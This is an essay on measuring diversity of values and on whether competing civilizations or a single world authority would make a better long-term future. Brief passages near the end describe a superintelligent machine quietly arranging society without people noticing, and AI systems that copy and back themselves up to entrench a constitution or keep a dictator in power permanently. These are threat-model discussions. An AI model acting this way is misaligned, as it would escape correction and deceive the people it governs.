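Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds a measure from the distance between each pair of things. Say that A and B are 1 unit apart, and that C is 4 units from each of them. The distance from an item to a set is its distance to the nearest member, so A is 1 unit from the set of B and C, and C is 4 units from the set of A and B. The diversity of a set S is then

V(S) = max over i in S of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

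In words, take out one member, find the diversity of the rest, and add the distance from the missing member to the rest. Do this for each member in turn and keep the largest total. For the three civilizations:

1. Set the diversity of a single civilization at 0.
2. A and B together then score 1, while A and C score 4, as do B and C.
3. For all three, taking out A leaves 4, and A's distance of 1 makes 5. Taking out B gives the same result. Taking out C leaves 1, and C's distance of 4 again makes 5.

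The total is 5. Losing A would reduce it to 4, but losing C would reduce it to 1, so losing C is four times as bad. Adding an exact copy of A would not change the total.

Starting from 0 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it implies that the last surviving civilization adds no diversity. Weitzman instead gives a single item a large constant value. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between sets that each contain at least one item, but it matters a great deal if everything might be lost.

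Distances like these fit a family tree in which A and B separated recently and C's line separated from theirs long before. Weitzman shows that his measure corresponds to the total length of the branches in such a tree. As a rough rule, an extinction reduces the measure by the length of the lost species' own branch.

### Which cranes should we save?

In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman (1993) applied the measure to the world's 15 species of crane. He took the distances from laboratory comparisons of the birds' DNA and asked specialists for their best guess of each species' chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. A computer then went through all 32,768 possible combinations of survivors to find how much expected diversity would rise if a given species became slightly less likely to die out.

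The whooping crane, a famous conservation cause in North America, had a 35 percent chance of extinction. But it has four close relatives, one of which is very secure, so most of its lineage would survive without it. The sandhill crane had only a 1 percent chance of extinction but has no close relatives. The same small improvement in survival chances added more than twice as much expected diversity when it went to the sandhill crane rather than the whooping crane.

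Weitzman found a stranger result with two African species, the black crowned and grey crowned cranes, which are closely related to each other but only very distantly to the other cranes. Their chances of extinction were 19 and 6 percent, so the chance of losing both was 1.14 percent. If conservationists could lower the safer species' risk by one percentage point by raising the more endangered one's risk by a point, the chance of losing both would fall to 1 percent (0.20 × 0.05). The chance of keeping both would also fall by the same amount. But losing both would end an ancient lineage, so the trade would increase expected diversity.

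This assumes that a percentage point of safety costs the same for every species. Reducing a large risk by a point is probably cheaper than reducing a small one by the same amount. If the same spending cuts every species' risk by the same proportion, the paradox disappears, and the Siberian crane comes first by a wide margin because it is both highly endangered and unlike the others.

Weitzman adds that people who want to save the whooping crane because it is majestic value something about the bird itself, not diversity. Many defenses of threatened cultures have the same form. Someone who loves Icelandic sagas has a reason to want Iceland's culture to survive, but that reason would be just as strong if every other country had similar sagas.

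### Boarding the ark

Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, combines diversity with these direct benefits. Noah has a limited budget and wants a simple list showing which species to board first. Weitzman's ranking is

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

where D is how distinctive the species is, U is its direct value, ΔP is how much protection would raise its chance of survival, and C is the cost of protection.

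Suppose we could raise the survival chance of either civilization A or civilization C by 0.2, at a cost of 1. A's distinctiveness is 1 and C's is 4. If each has a direct value of 2, A scores 0.6 and C scores 1.2, so we should help C. If A's direct value is 10 instead, perhaps because more people live there, A scores 2.2 and we should help A. A civilization's direct value includes the lives of everyone in it, so it would usually outweigh distinctiveness unless we thought diversity very important. To use the formula, we have to put direct value and distinctiveness on one scale, but the formula doesn't determine how many lives a unit of distinctiveness is worth.

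Noah's best policy is also extreme, giving full protection to a favored group and as little as possible to the rest. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains this with two species whose chances of survival are 99 percent and 1 percent. If we can raise either chance by one point at the same cost, we should choose the species at 99 percent.

Imagine two libraries, one with a 99 percent chance of surviving a flood and the other with a 1 percent chance. Each has 100 books found nowhere else, and both have copies of another 100. Making the safer library completely safe saves two books on average, one unique and one shared. Raising the other library's chance from 1 to 2 percent saves only one, because the shared books will almost certainly survive in the safer library anyway.

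This is reasonable advice about books. If we applied it to civilizations, we would abandon an endangered people because a similar people was already safe, even though a people's claim to help doesn't depend on how unusual they are.

Weitzman's ranking also treats each species' survival as independent of the others'. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, argue that this assumption suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a living ecosystem. They show that when one species eats another, it can be better to protect the prey even if the predator ranks higher. Agencies have still used the ranking, and New Zealand changed some of its conservation spending as a result.

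Suppose a civilization of raiders is worth 6 and the farmers they live off are worth 5. Each point of safety for the farmers gives the raiders half a point, while each point for the raiders takes a fifth of a point from the farmers. Once we count these effects and how they feed back on each other, a point of protection is worth about 4.5 if it goes to the raiders and 7.3 if it goes to the farmers.

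### Counting attributes

Distances show that A differs from C but not how. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, start instead with the attributes that make things alike or different. For example, whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, while sharks are fish. Each attribute has a weight that reflects its importance, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. An attribute counts only once, however many members share it.

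Suppose that, of the three civilizations, A and B share a code of honor with a weight of 3, and each also has its own form of worship with a weight of 1. C is devoted to contemplation, which has a weight of 4. The total is 3 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 9. Losing A removes only its worship and lowers the total by 1, while losing C lowers it by 4, the same losses as before. The total is 4 higher than before because a civilization on its own now scores 4 instead of 0.

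This approach also shows why a civilization's importance to diversity can change. Nehring and Puppe compare a species of rhinoceros with an unusual species that has several distant relatives. If we can save only one, the unusual species adds more diversity today. But all rhinoceroses are endangered, so the rhinoceros species we could save might eventually be the only one left with the attributes they share. Someone who cares enough about the distant future should save the rhinoceros. By the same reasoning, the last secure member of a declining family of civilizations may matter more than a civilization that looks more unusual now.

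With many civilizations, there are too many weights for anyone to judge. Any group of civilizations might share an attribute that the others lack, so there are 7 possible attributes for three civilizations and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, and someone would have to decide how important each one is.

Comparing civilizations in pairs is much easier, but it can fail to show that one group lacks a moral view found in another. Suppose we describe each civilization by its answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether people may own land and whether they may eat animals. An example from Nehring and Puppe's work can be read as two groups of four civilizations. In both groups, every civilization disagrees with every other about exactly two questions, so every pair is the same distance apart. Yet the first group has disagreement on each of the four questions, while the second is unanimous on one.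 If all the civilizations in the second group agree that people may eat animals, that group lacks the opposing view, which the first group includes.

### When nearly everyone lives in one civilization

Neither measure changes if A grows until it contains almost everyone. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, offer a family of measures that take account of both population and similarity. The similarity between two civilizations runs from 0, if they have nothing in common, to 1, if they are identical. A number called the order determines how much rare civilizations count. At order 2, the formula is

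D = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ zᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is civilization i's share of the population and zᵢⱼ is the similarity between civilizations i and j. The sum is the average similarity between the civilizations of two people picked at random. If everyone lives in one civilization, it is 1, and so is D. As *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), Leinster's book on the subject, explains, we can read D as the effective number of completely dissimilar groups.

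The function exp(−d) converts a distance d into a similarity. The similarity is about 0.37 between A and B, and about 0.02 between C and each of them. If the three have equal populations, they amount to 2.36 effective civilizations. If A has 98 percent of the people and B and C have 1 percent each, they amount to only 1.03. The table compares this effective number with the two other measures.

| Situation | Total distance | Attribute weight | Effective number |
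|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C with equal populations | 5 | 9 | 2.36 |
| 98 percent of people in A, 1 percent each in B and C | 5 | 9 | 1.03 |
| A disappears, B and C equal | 4 | 8 | 1.96 |
| C disappears, A and B equal | 1 | 5 | 1.46 |
| An exact copy of A joins them, all four equal | 5 | 9 | 2.11 |

The last row illustrates Nehring and Puppe's distinction between absolute and relative conceptions of diversity. If diversity means richness (the absolute conception), adding a copy of A doesn't reduce it, but if it means heterogeneity (the relative conception), the copy reduces it by making the whole more uniform. Someone who wants each way of life to exist somewhere should use an absolute measure, while someone worried that one way of life will dominate the others needs a relative one.

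*Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) points out that relative measures don't always favor equal shares, because some groups resemble each other. In our example, the division with the highest effective number, 2.41, has about 30 percent of people each in A and B and 40 percent in C. A planner who maximized this score would therefore want more people in the most unusual civilization, whether or not they liked living there.

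The order is harder to justify. At order 0, the lopsided world has 1.38 effective civilizations instead of 1.03, because tiny C counts for more. Nehring and Puppe object that nobody has explained what the order stands for or why we should choose one order over another. They suggest imagining a visitor who meets a fixed number of people at random, and asking how much diversity the visitor would find on average. In the lopsided world, a visitor who met 10 people would on average find attributes with a total weight of 4.5 out of 9, and one who met 100 would find 7.2. This makes the choice easier to understand, but we still have to decide how many people the visitor meets.

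### How far apart are real societies?

Michael Muthukrishna and his co-authors estimate the distance between real cultures with the cultural fixation index, which is borrowed from genetics. Geneticists compare how common each version of a gene is in two populations. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that the index does the same for cultural traits, measuring how far groups differ from what we would expect if everyone learned from everyone else.

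For one yes-or-no question and two countries of equal size, the index is the share of the total variation in answers that lies between the countries. If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in the other think children should be obedient, the index is only 0.04. It is 0 if the percentages are the same, and 1 if everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no. The full index combines many questions.

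The data came from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and other subjects since 1981. According to *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, the original version used answers from 170,247 people in 85 countries between 2005 and 2014. Distances from the United States ranged from 0.025 to 0.192 among the home countries of foreign students at an American business school. Most of the variation in people's answers therefore seems to lie within countries, so a great deal of disagreement could remain even if all the differences between countries disappeared.

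The index seems to measure something that affects how groups behave. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* reports that among four groups of herders in Kenya, larger cultural distances predicted less cooperation between groups. But researchers often use only distances from the United States, as *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World* does, and these can't measure diversity because two countries that are each 0.1 from the United States could be nearly identical or very different from each other. To apply Weitzman's formula to 85 countries, we would need all 3,570 pairwise distances.

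*Machine Learning Culture* instead measures distance by how accurately a computer can tell from a person's survey answers which of two countries they come from. This could detect differences that a question-by-question comparison misses. Suppose half the people in each of two countries believe in God, and half favor strict obedience. In one country the believers favor obedience, and in the other the unbelievers do. Neither question alone would show a difference, but a program that looks at both answers together could identify everyone's country. This is an important advantage because a value system is a combination of commitments.

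Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have diverged on most values, while neighbors have become more alike. This pattern shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose the distance between neighboring countries A and B falls from 1 to 0.5, while country C moves from 4 to 5 units away from both. Weitzman's measure of total diversity rises from 5 to 5.5, but nearly all of that diversity now depends on C.

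Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, try to explain the origins of cultural distances. They argue that migration and economic change left people with inherited traits that no longer suited their surroundings. In their account, societies then adapted, passed down traits and borrowed from one another, and the fitter traits spread. The theory predicts larger cultural distances between societies whose ancestors' environments differed more, and more diversity within societies descended from more varied prehistoric populations, despite pressure to conform.

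Their evidence for these predictions comes from folklore, music, pictures of common concepts, and the spread of people's norms and attitudes. Folklore and music may preserve older differences than any survey could, but two peoples with very different songs can still agree about what is worth doing. The evidence on norms and attitudes therefore bears most directly on diversity of values.

### Choosing the questions and the scale

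Any measure of the distance between two value systems depends on which values we compare. A survey with ten questions about religion and one about war gives religion ten times the weight, unless someone corrects for this. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the World Values Survey to two main dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Two countries with the same scores on both dimensions could still disagree completely about the treatment of animals.

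Weitzman told critics of his distances between crane species to propose better ones, since no one can say how diverse a group is without saying how different its species are. That is a fair demand, but he had something definite to measure in the cranes' DNA. People with different values will disagree about which moral differences are large, just as they can disagree about distances in the Saturation View's landscape of experiences.

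Even if researchers agreed on the order of the distances, they would still need to choose a scale. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) converts a distance d to a similarity using exp(−ud), where the researcher chooses u. Our example used u = 1. With u = 0.1, the same three civilizations with equal populations count as 1.2 effective civilizations, and with u = 10 they count as 3. Anyone who reports an effective number of civilizations should also report how it changes with u.

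### Do people live by what they tell a survey?

Surveys record what people say they value. Nearly everyone in two countries might say that honesty is important, even though officials in one routinely take bribes. People in a dictatorship may also give whatever answers seem safe. Surveys can therefore understate or exaggerate the differences between societies.

Researchers can check survey answers against behavior. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* measures how similar countries are by the food and drink that interest their Facebook users, and compares the results with Inglehart and Welzel's map. But behavior needs interpretation too. Two peoples may both fast for a month, one to obey God and the other for their health. Someone who values diversity of lives could count the fasting without knowing the reasons for it, but a measure of diversity of values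 has to include them.

### Borrowing breaks the family tree

A species inherits its genes almost entirely from its own ancestors, so a tree describes the cranes fairly well. In a perfect tree, the two largest distances among any three species are equal. The demoiselle and blue cranes are 110 and 111 units from the Eurasian crane, and 60 units from each other. Civilizations, however, can borrow from distant branches, as Japan took Buddhism from the Asian mainland while keeping Shinto.

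Suppose one civilization is contemplative and egalitarian, a second is contemplative and hierarchical, and a third is warlike and hierarchical. Each of these four attributes has a weight of 1. The second civilization is 1 unit from each of the others, which are 2 units apart, so the distances don't fit a tree. If a single civilization scores 2, Weitzman's formula gives the three a total of 5, even though there are only four attributes. The formula adds 1 for the second civilization because it differs from each of the others, although they already have both of its attributes between them.

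Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, observe that real distances rarely fit a tree, and that even genetic distances need not. Counting attributes handles borrowing better, if we know which attributes to count. One could argue that contemplation in a hierarchical society is a distinct good, as Nozick's emphasis on how parts fit together might suggest. The combination would then be a fifth attribute, and Weitzman's total of 5 would be right after all.

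### Atrocities raise the score

Now suppose a civilization devoted to torture joins A, B and C. It is 4 units from each of them and has the same population. Weitzman's total rises from 5 to 9, the attribute total from 9 to 13, and the effective number from 2.36 to 3.25. On every measure, the torturers add more diversity than A does. The effective number would start to fall if they grew past about 58 percent of the population, but the same would be true of any civilization equally far from the others, whatever its values.

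If the torturers gave up cruelty and adopted A's way of life, all three scores would fall. Similarly, when the last countries to allow slavery abolished it, laws about slavery became less diverse, and an index that included those laws would have recorded this progress as a loss.

Baum and Owe discuss a simpler case from Bouville: most prisoners are men, so a government could make its prisons more diverse by locking up more women. One solution is to keep the diversity score and subtract the harm separately, which fits Baum and Owe's view that other values can outweigh diversity. In the Noah's Ark formula, the torturers would have a distinctiveness of 4 and a direct value of perhaps minus 1,000.

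Another solution is to leave unacceptable civilizations out of the calculation. This avoids counting cruelty toward diversity, but it also ignores anything else distinctive about the torturers, such as an unusual kind of music. Nehring and Puppe's approach lets us give the music a weight of 1 and the cruelty a weight of 0, so the torturers would add 1 unit of diversity instead of 4.

Nehring and Puppe don't allow attributes such as cruelty to have negative weights. Allowing this would bring back, in an extreme form, the Saturation View's problem of counting additional suffering too little. Each attribute counts only once, so a second civilization devoted to torture would not lower the score at all.

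## Would a competitive plural future be better than a unified one?

Suppose someone is convinced that diversity of values is good for its own sake and has settled on a way to measure it. They might conclude that the best future is one in which independent civilizations compete, with no authority above them. To get there, they need three further premises:

1. Independent powers keep their values different.
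2. A single authority would make values more alike.
3. The extra diversity is worth more than whatever the world loses by having no common authority.

### Do independent powers stay different?

Governments have often pushed other countries into sharing their values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mentions that Britain pressed many countries to abolish slavery, that conquerors converted whole peoples to their religion, and that Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. Some of these changes are welcome, but they all made countries more alike. Peaceful contact can do the same. In *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, Hanson blames several centuries of easier talk, travel and trade for the loss of deep differences between cultures. Competition can also make rivals alike, because each has to copy whatever helps the others win.

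Independence can also make each country more uniform internally. The Ottoman Empire let its Christian and Jewish communities run their own courts for matters such as marriage, though it ranked them below Muslims. After the empire collapsed, Greece and Turkey agreed in 1923 to exchange more than a million Orthodox Christians for several hundred thousand Muslims. Most of the people moved had no choice, and both countries ended up with much less religious variety. But the empire had not kept its minorities safe either. Its government organized the mass killing of Armenians during the First World War.

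Civilizations around different stars might find it easier to stay different. Forethought thinks a group that holds a star system could plausibly defend it even against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit targets from light-years away, while the defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Distance would also slow the spread of foreign ideas. The first premise is therefore more plausible for the far future than for Earth today, although a civilization's values could still change from within.

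### One authority, many ways of life

A unified future is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and who gets which territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

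A dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic whose citizens pursued very different goals, as citizens of liberal democracies do now. So could a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise interfered so little that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom uses the term so broadly that a singleton doesn't need a government. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, he would count them as a single agency, and therefore a singleton, even if they remained independent.

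Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers might not be able to. It could stop arms races. It could also prevent a race to colonize space, which, in a model of Hanson's, would lead competing settlers to burn up resources that everyone might have shared. If competition were pushing humanity toward something terrible, a singleton could also change which traits help people survive and reproduce.

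The main risk is that a bad singleton would have no neighbors to correct it. When a state ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its rivals may overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that do better.

A democratic singleton might not protect variety. Forethought warns that a majority could ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. The second premise therefore holds for only some unified orders. A single set of rules can leave room for more values than many local ones do, as Crowder argued about national laws.

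### Kant's case for separate states

Immanuel Kant thought that separate states, even at the risk of war, were better than a single power that had absorbed the others. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he compares independent states to people living without laws. Each state judges its own case and can enforce its rights only by fighting, but winning a war doesn't show who was right. He thinks that in theory states should accept common laws backed by force, as individuals have, which would lead to a world republic. But states don't want this, so he proposes a growing alliance that prevents war and leaves each member its freedom, while admitting that war could still break out.

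Kant fears a *universal monarchy*, in which one power absorbs all the others. He argues that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He thinks every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world, but differences of language and religion keep peoples apart. These differences also cause hatred and provide excuses for war. Kant hopes that as culture advances, people will agree more about principles, and a balance among vigorous competitors will then keep the peace.

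This is an argument for separate powers, not for different values. Kant thinks differences of language and religion are useful because they make it harder for anyone to rule the world. He believes there are many historical faiths but only one true religion and one morality, so he says in a footnote that it is as odd to speak of different religions as of different moralities.

There are several possibilities besides Kant's lawless states and his universal monarchy. The table compares four arrangements, two of them plural and two with a common authority.

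| Arrangement | Who has the final say | What keeps values different | Main danger to diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals without common rules | Whoever is strong enough | Distance and strong defenses | Conquest, or copying whatever wins |
| Bargaining civilizations | Each civilization, within the deals it has made | Each controls its own resources | Stronger parties extort resources from weaker ones |
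| A minimal common order | A shared authority on the use of force, and each community on everything else | People want different things | People come to want the same things |
| A curator | One authority | Deliberate policy | The authority changes its mind |

### What could civilizations gain by bargaining?

Rival civilizations without common rules would be in the lawless condition Kant described, but with far more powerful weapons than existed in his time. They could do much better by trading. In an example from Forethought, most people want a comfortable future of a familiar kind, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then get a future close to the best it could want.

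People with different values can also trade favors. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Forethought calls this moral trade. Civilizations would have further reasons to trade if they differed in which places they valued, how patient they were, or how they felt about risk.

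The same resources can sometimes satisfy two value systems at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a *hybrid good*. Hybrid goods are efficient, but they may reduce diversity because one shared society replaces two different ones.

Forethought thinks trade is the most likely route to a future at least half as good as the best feasible one, but only if some of the people with power hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They could be as few as one in a million, but if only a handful of people have power, there may be nobody with that view to bargain. The parties must also be able to rely on each other's promises, which advanced AI might make possible by enforcing contracts.

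Their values must also make a deal possible. Two sides gain little from a deal if both always want more resources and each has its own very particular use for them. Two peoples who care most about worship but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer a people who cared mostly about nature. So value systems that look similar can be harder to reconcile than ones that look very different.

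Threats could undo these gains. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, Alice will spend the resources on things he doesn't value. Either way, he would prefer a world without Alice. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have to people with fewer scruples.

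Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous. Suppose a unit of resources used to carry out a threat does a hundred times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If civilizations used 1 percent of their resources to carry out threats, the harm would cancel all the good from the other 99 percent. A common authority could punish threats, but Forethought isn't sure that all civilizations would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

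### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick describes a common order that does little more than prevent force. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, this framework protects communities from one another and protects each person's freedom to join or leave them. Members of a community can agree to live by much stricter rules. Socialists, for example, can share all their property as long as they don't force anyone else to.

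Nozick argues against a single ideal society on the grounds that people differ and that we know too little. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Essential Scholars, 2023) describes how he lists very different people, including Elizabeth Taylor and Bertrand Russell, to make it hard to believe that one kind of community would be ideal for everyone. Even if there were a single best society, he doubts that we know enough to describe it. He asks readers to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us.

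Some utopians want everyone to live in their kind of society. Nozick calls them missionaries if they rely on persuasion and imperialists if they would use force. His framework allows missionary work but not conquest. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, adds that imperialists can still run their own community as they like. A civilization that valued conquest above all else could exist within the framework, but it could never act on that value.

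Bader explains that Nozick counts a community as a utopia for its members if none of them can imagine another lasting community they would rather join. They must also stay because they prefer to, not because someone forces them or because moving is too hard. By this standard, variety is good only as far as people want different things. If everyone wanted the same kind of community, Bader says, a varied set of communities would be worse than a uniform one.

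The framework also counts only people's preferences about their own community. It has to disregard their preferences about how others live, because nobody could satisfy all of those at once. This excludes the imperialist's wish that everyone follow one creed and also the wish that many creeds continue to have followers, so someone who values diversity for its own sake gets no special consideration.

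A way of life might attract only a small following under such a system. Nozick's example was Israel in the 1970s, where people could choose between ordinary life and an attractive socialist community, the kibbutz. About 6 percent of adults had chosen the kibbutz, which was enough to keep the kibbutzim going but not to organize a whole society around them.

Nozick's framework often appeals to people who like the idea of many independent societies. But an authority that could enforce the framework's rules across a galaxy, and decide who may settle where, would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Nozick allows that the framework might have no central authority, but then the communities would need another way to stop the imperialists.

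### Would separate civilizations produce too little variety?

In economics, a *public good* is something, such as clean air, that benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. People tend to produce too little of such goods because each would rather let others pay. In his 2026 replies to comments on Forethought's draft about the Saturation View, MacAskill suggests that variety might be a moral public good. If everyone tries to make their own life as good as possible, they may all choose the same kind of life, even though they would all prefer a more varied world.

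Suppose ten civilizations agree that one way of life is best, and that living it is worth 10 to each of them. Any other way of life is worth only 9. They also value variety, so each additional way of life in the world is worth 0.3 to every civilization.

Suppose ten civilizations share one way of life, and each starts with a welfare of 10. A civilization that switches to a different way of life loses 1 and gains only 0.3 from the added variety, so none will switch on its own. But if nine of them switch, each to something different, every civilization gains 2.7 from the added variety. The nine that switched end up with 11.7 each, and the one that didn't has 12.7. All ten are better off than before, though each would rather be the one that doesn't switch. They could agree by treaty to take turns in that position, or a common authority could organize the switch.

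The problem doesn't arise if the civilizations sincerely disagree about how to live. A people who think contemplation is the best life don't have to give anything up to differ from a people who prefer adventure. Disagreement about values can therefore be useful as a means in another way, because it produces varied lives without requiring anyone to live a life they consider worse. Independence alone doesn't have this effect once everyone values the same life.

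### Can one authority keep diversity alive?

A single authority could also maintain variety deliberately. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep an "internal ecology" of different societies, so that a mistake in one region would not ruin everything. He also imagines a superintelligent machine increasing diversity within its domain if that helped it achieve its goals. In both cases, the authority wants variety as a means, and it would have no reason to maintain it if it found an easier way to avoid mistakes. Variety would be safer under an authority that valued it for its own sake.

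The artificial origin of the resulting societies would not be enough to show that they were museum exhibits rather than real cultures, because people can become sincerely attached to something that an outsider designed. In the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, cloth manufacturers and enthusiasts invented many of the tartans now associated with particular Scottish clans, but families who wear them at weddings are not pretending to care about them.

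The authority's later actions matter more. Habermas's argument about traditions implies that a culture stays alive only if its members remain free to give it up. An authority that stopped them from doing so would preserve only the culture's outward forms.

A less controlling authority could try to maintain a range of societies without insisting on any particular one. It could set aside territory for new societies, stop rich civilizations from buying up poor ones, and help the last followers of a declining way of life start again elsewhere. Similarly, a city can keep rents low for artists without telling them what to paint. This approach would probably preserve a good deal of variety, although some ways of life would still end when nobody wanted to continue them.

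Another problem with Bostrom's barely noticeable machine is that citizens might believe their own efforts had kept their traditions alive when the machine had arranged it. They could be mistaken about this even if their devotion to the traditions was sincere.

### How much loss is diversity worth?

The third premise depends on how much diversity counts compared with everything else. Let *M* stand for everything else that is good about a future, such as happiness and safety, and set it at 1 for the unified future. Let *D* be a future's diversity, scored from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the weight we give to diversity. The value of a future is then

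V = M + wD

Suppose the plural future scores 0.8 for diversity, the unified one scores 0.3, and diversity has a weight of 0.05. Diversity then adds 0.04 to the plural future and 0.015 to the unified one, a difference of 0.025. The plural future is better only if it loses less than 2.5 percent of other value through war, waste and failures to cooperate.

The table shows how this limit changes with the weight, and what happens if the unified order is a tolerant one that scores 0.7.

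| Weight on diversity | Largest loss the plural future can afford, if the unified one scores 0.3 | The same, if the unified one scores 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 5% |

Baum and Owe would give diversity little weight at most, which puts them near the top of the table. Someone with that view should choose the plural future only if independence has almost no downsides. The unified order's score matters as much as the weight. If a curator or a minimal order scored 0.8, diversity would give no reason to prefer independent powers.

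Extinction would destroy diversity along with everything else. If diversity has a weight of 0.05, and the plural future scores 0.8 on it and the unified future 0.3, an extra 2.4 percent risk of extinction would cancel the plural future's advantage, even if the two futures were otherwise equally good.

Forethought gives an example in which governments should stay separate. In it, advanced biological weapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone, and governments can reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero by forming a strong world government. But this government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable. Staying separate preserves 99 percent of the expected value, compared with 95 percent for uniting. If the risk of extinction were above 5 percent, the governments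 should unite. Forethought assumes the 5 percent loss, and people who dislike authoritarian rule could accept that figure without valuing diversity for its own sake.

These calculations leave out the usefulness of diversity, which may matter more. In the earlier example of ten civilizations that might each have the wrong values, dividing control more than doubled expected value under one assumption. A weight of 0.05 could never make that much difference.

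### Which future is easier to undo?

Independent powers may also be preferable because they may be able to unite later, whereas a unified world may be unable to divide again. Its values or institutions could become so entrenched that they persist indefinitely, which is called *lock-in*. Bostrom thinks a singleton might become permanently stable if surveillance and mind-control technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

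Forethought explains how advanced AI could have this effect. People could task AI systems with enforcing a constitution. The systems could make exact copies of themselves, store backups in many places, and compare themselves with the originals to check that their goals had not changed. Kant expected a universal monarchy to weaken as it grew and eventually fall apart, but one run by such systems might not. A dictator who could at first hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and by then have the AI needed to stay in power permanently. Forethought considers some form of lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

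But a plural future can also be hard to undo. If star systems are easy to defend, the first division of space could last forever, locking in each group's values along with its territory. A cruel civilization would then be as safe from interference as a kind one. If later generations decided that everyone needed common rules, they couldn't impose them on colonists who had already left for other galaxies at close to the speed of light.

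Forethought suggests temporarily banning anyone from claiming or settling territory in space, and requiring major treaties to be reauthorized periodically. Measures like these might keep more options open than either dividing space now or uniting now. A world government whose powers lapsed every fifty years unless its citizens renewed them could be easier to undo than a hundred fortified civilizations, provided that it gave up power when those powers lapsed.

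This argument depends on people's ability to correct mistakes, not on their having different values. If the hundred civilizations were identical but each could still change course, later generations could experiment and improve. They couldn't do so if the civilizations were all different but their founders had locked in their values.
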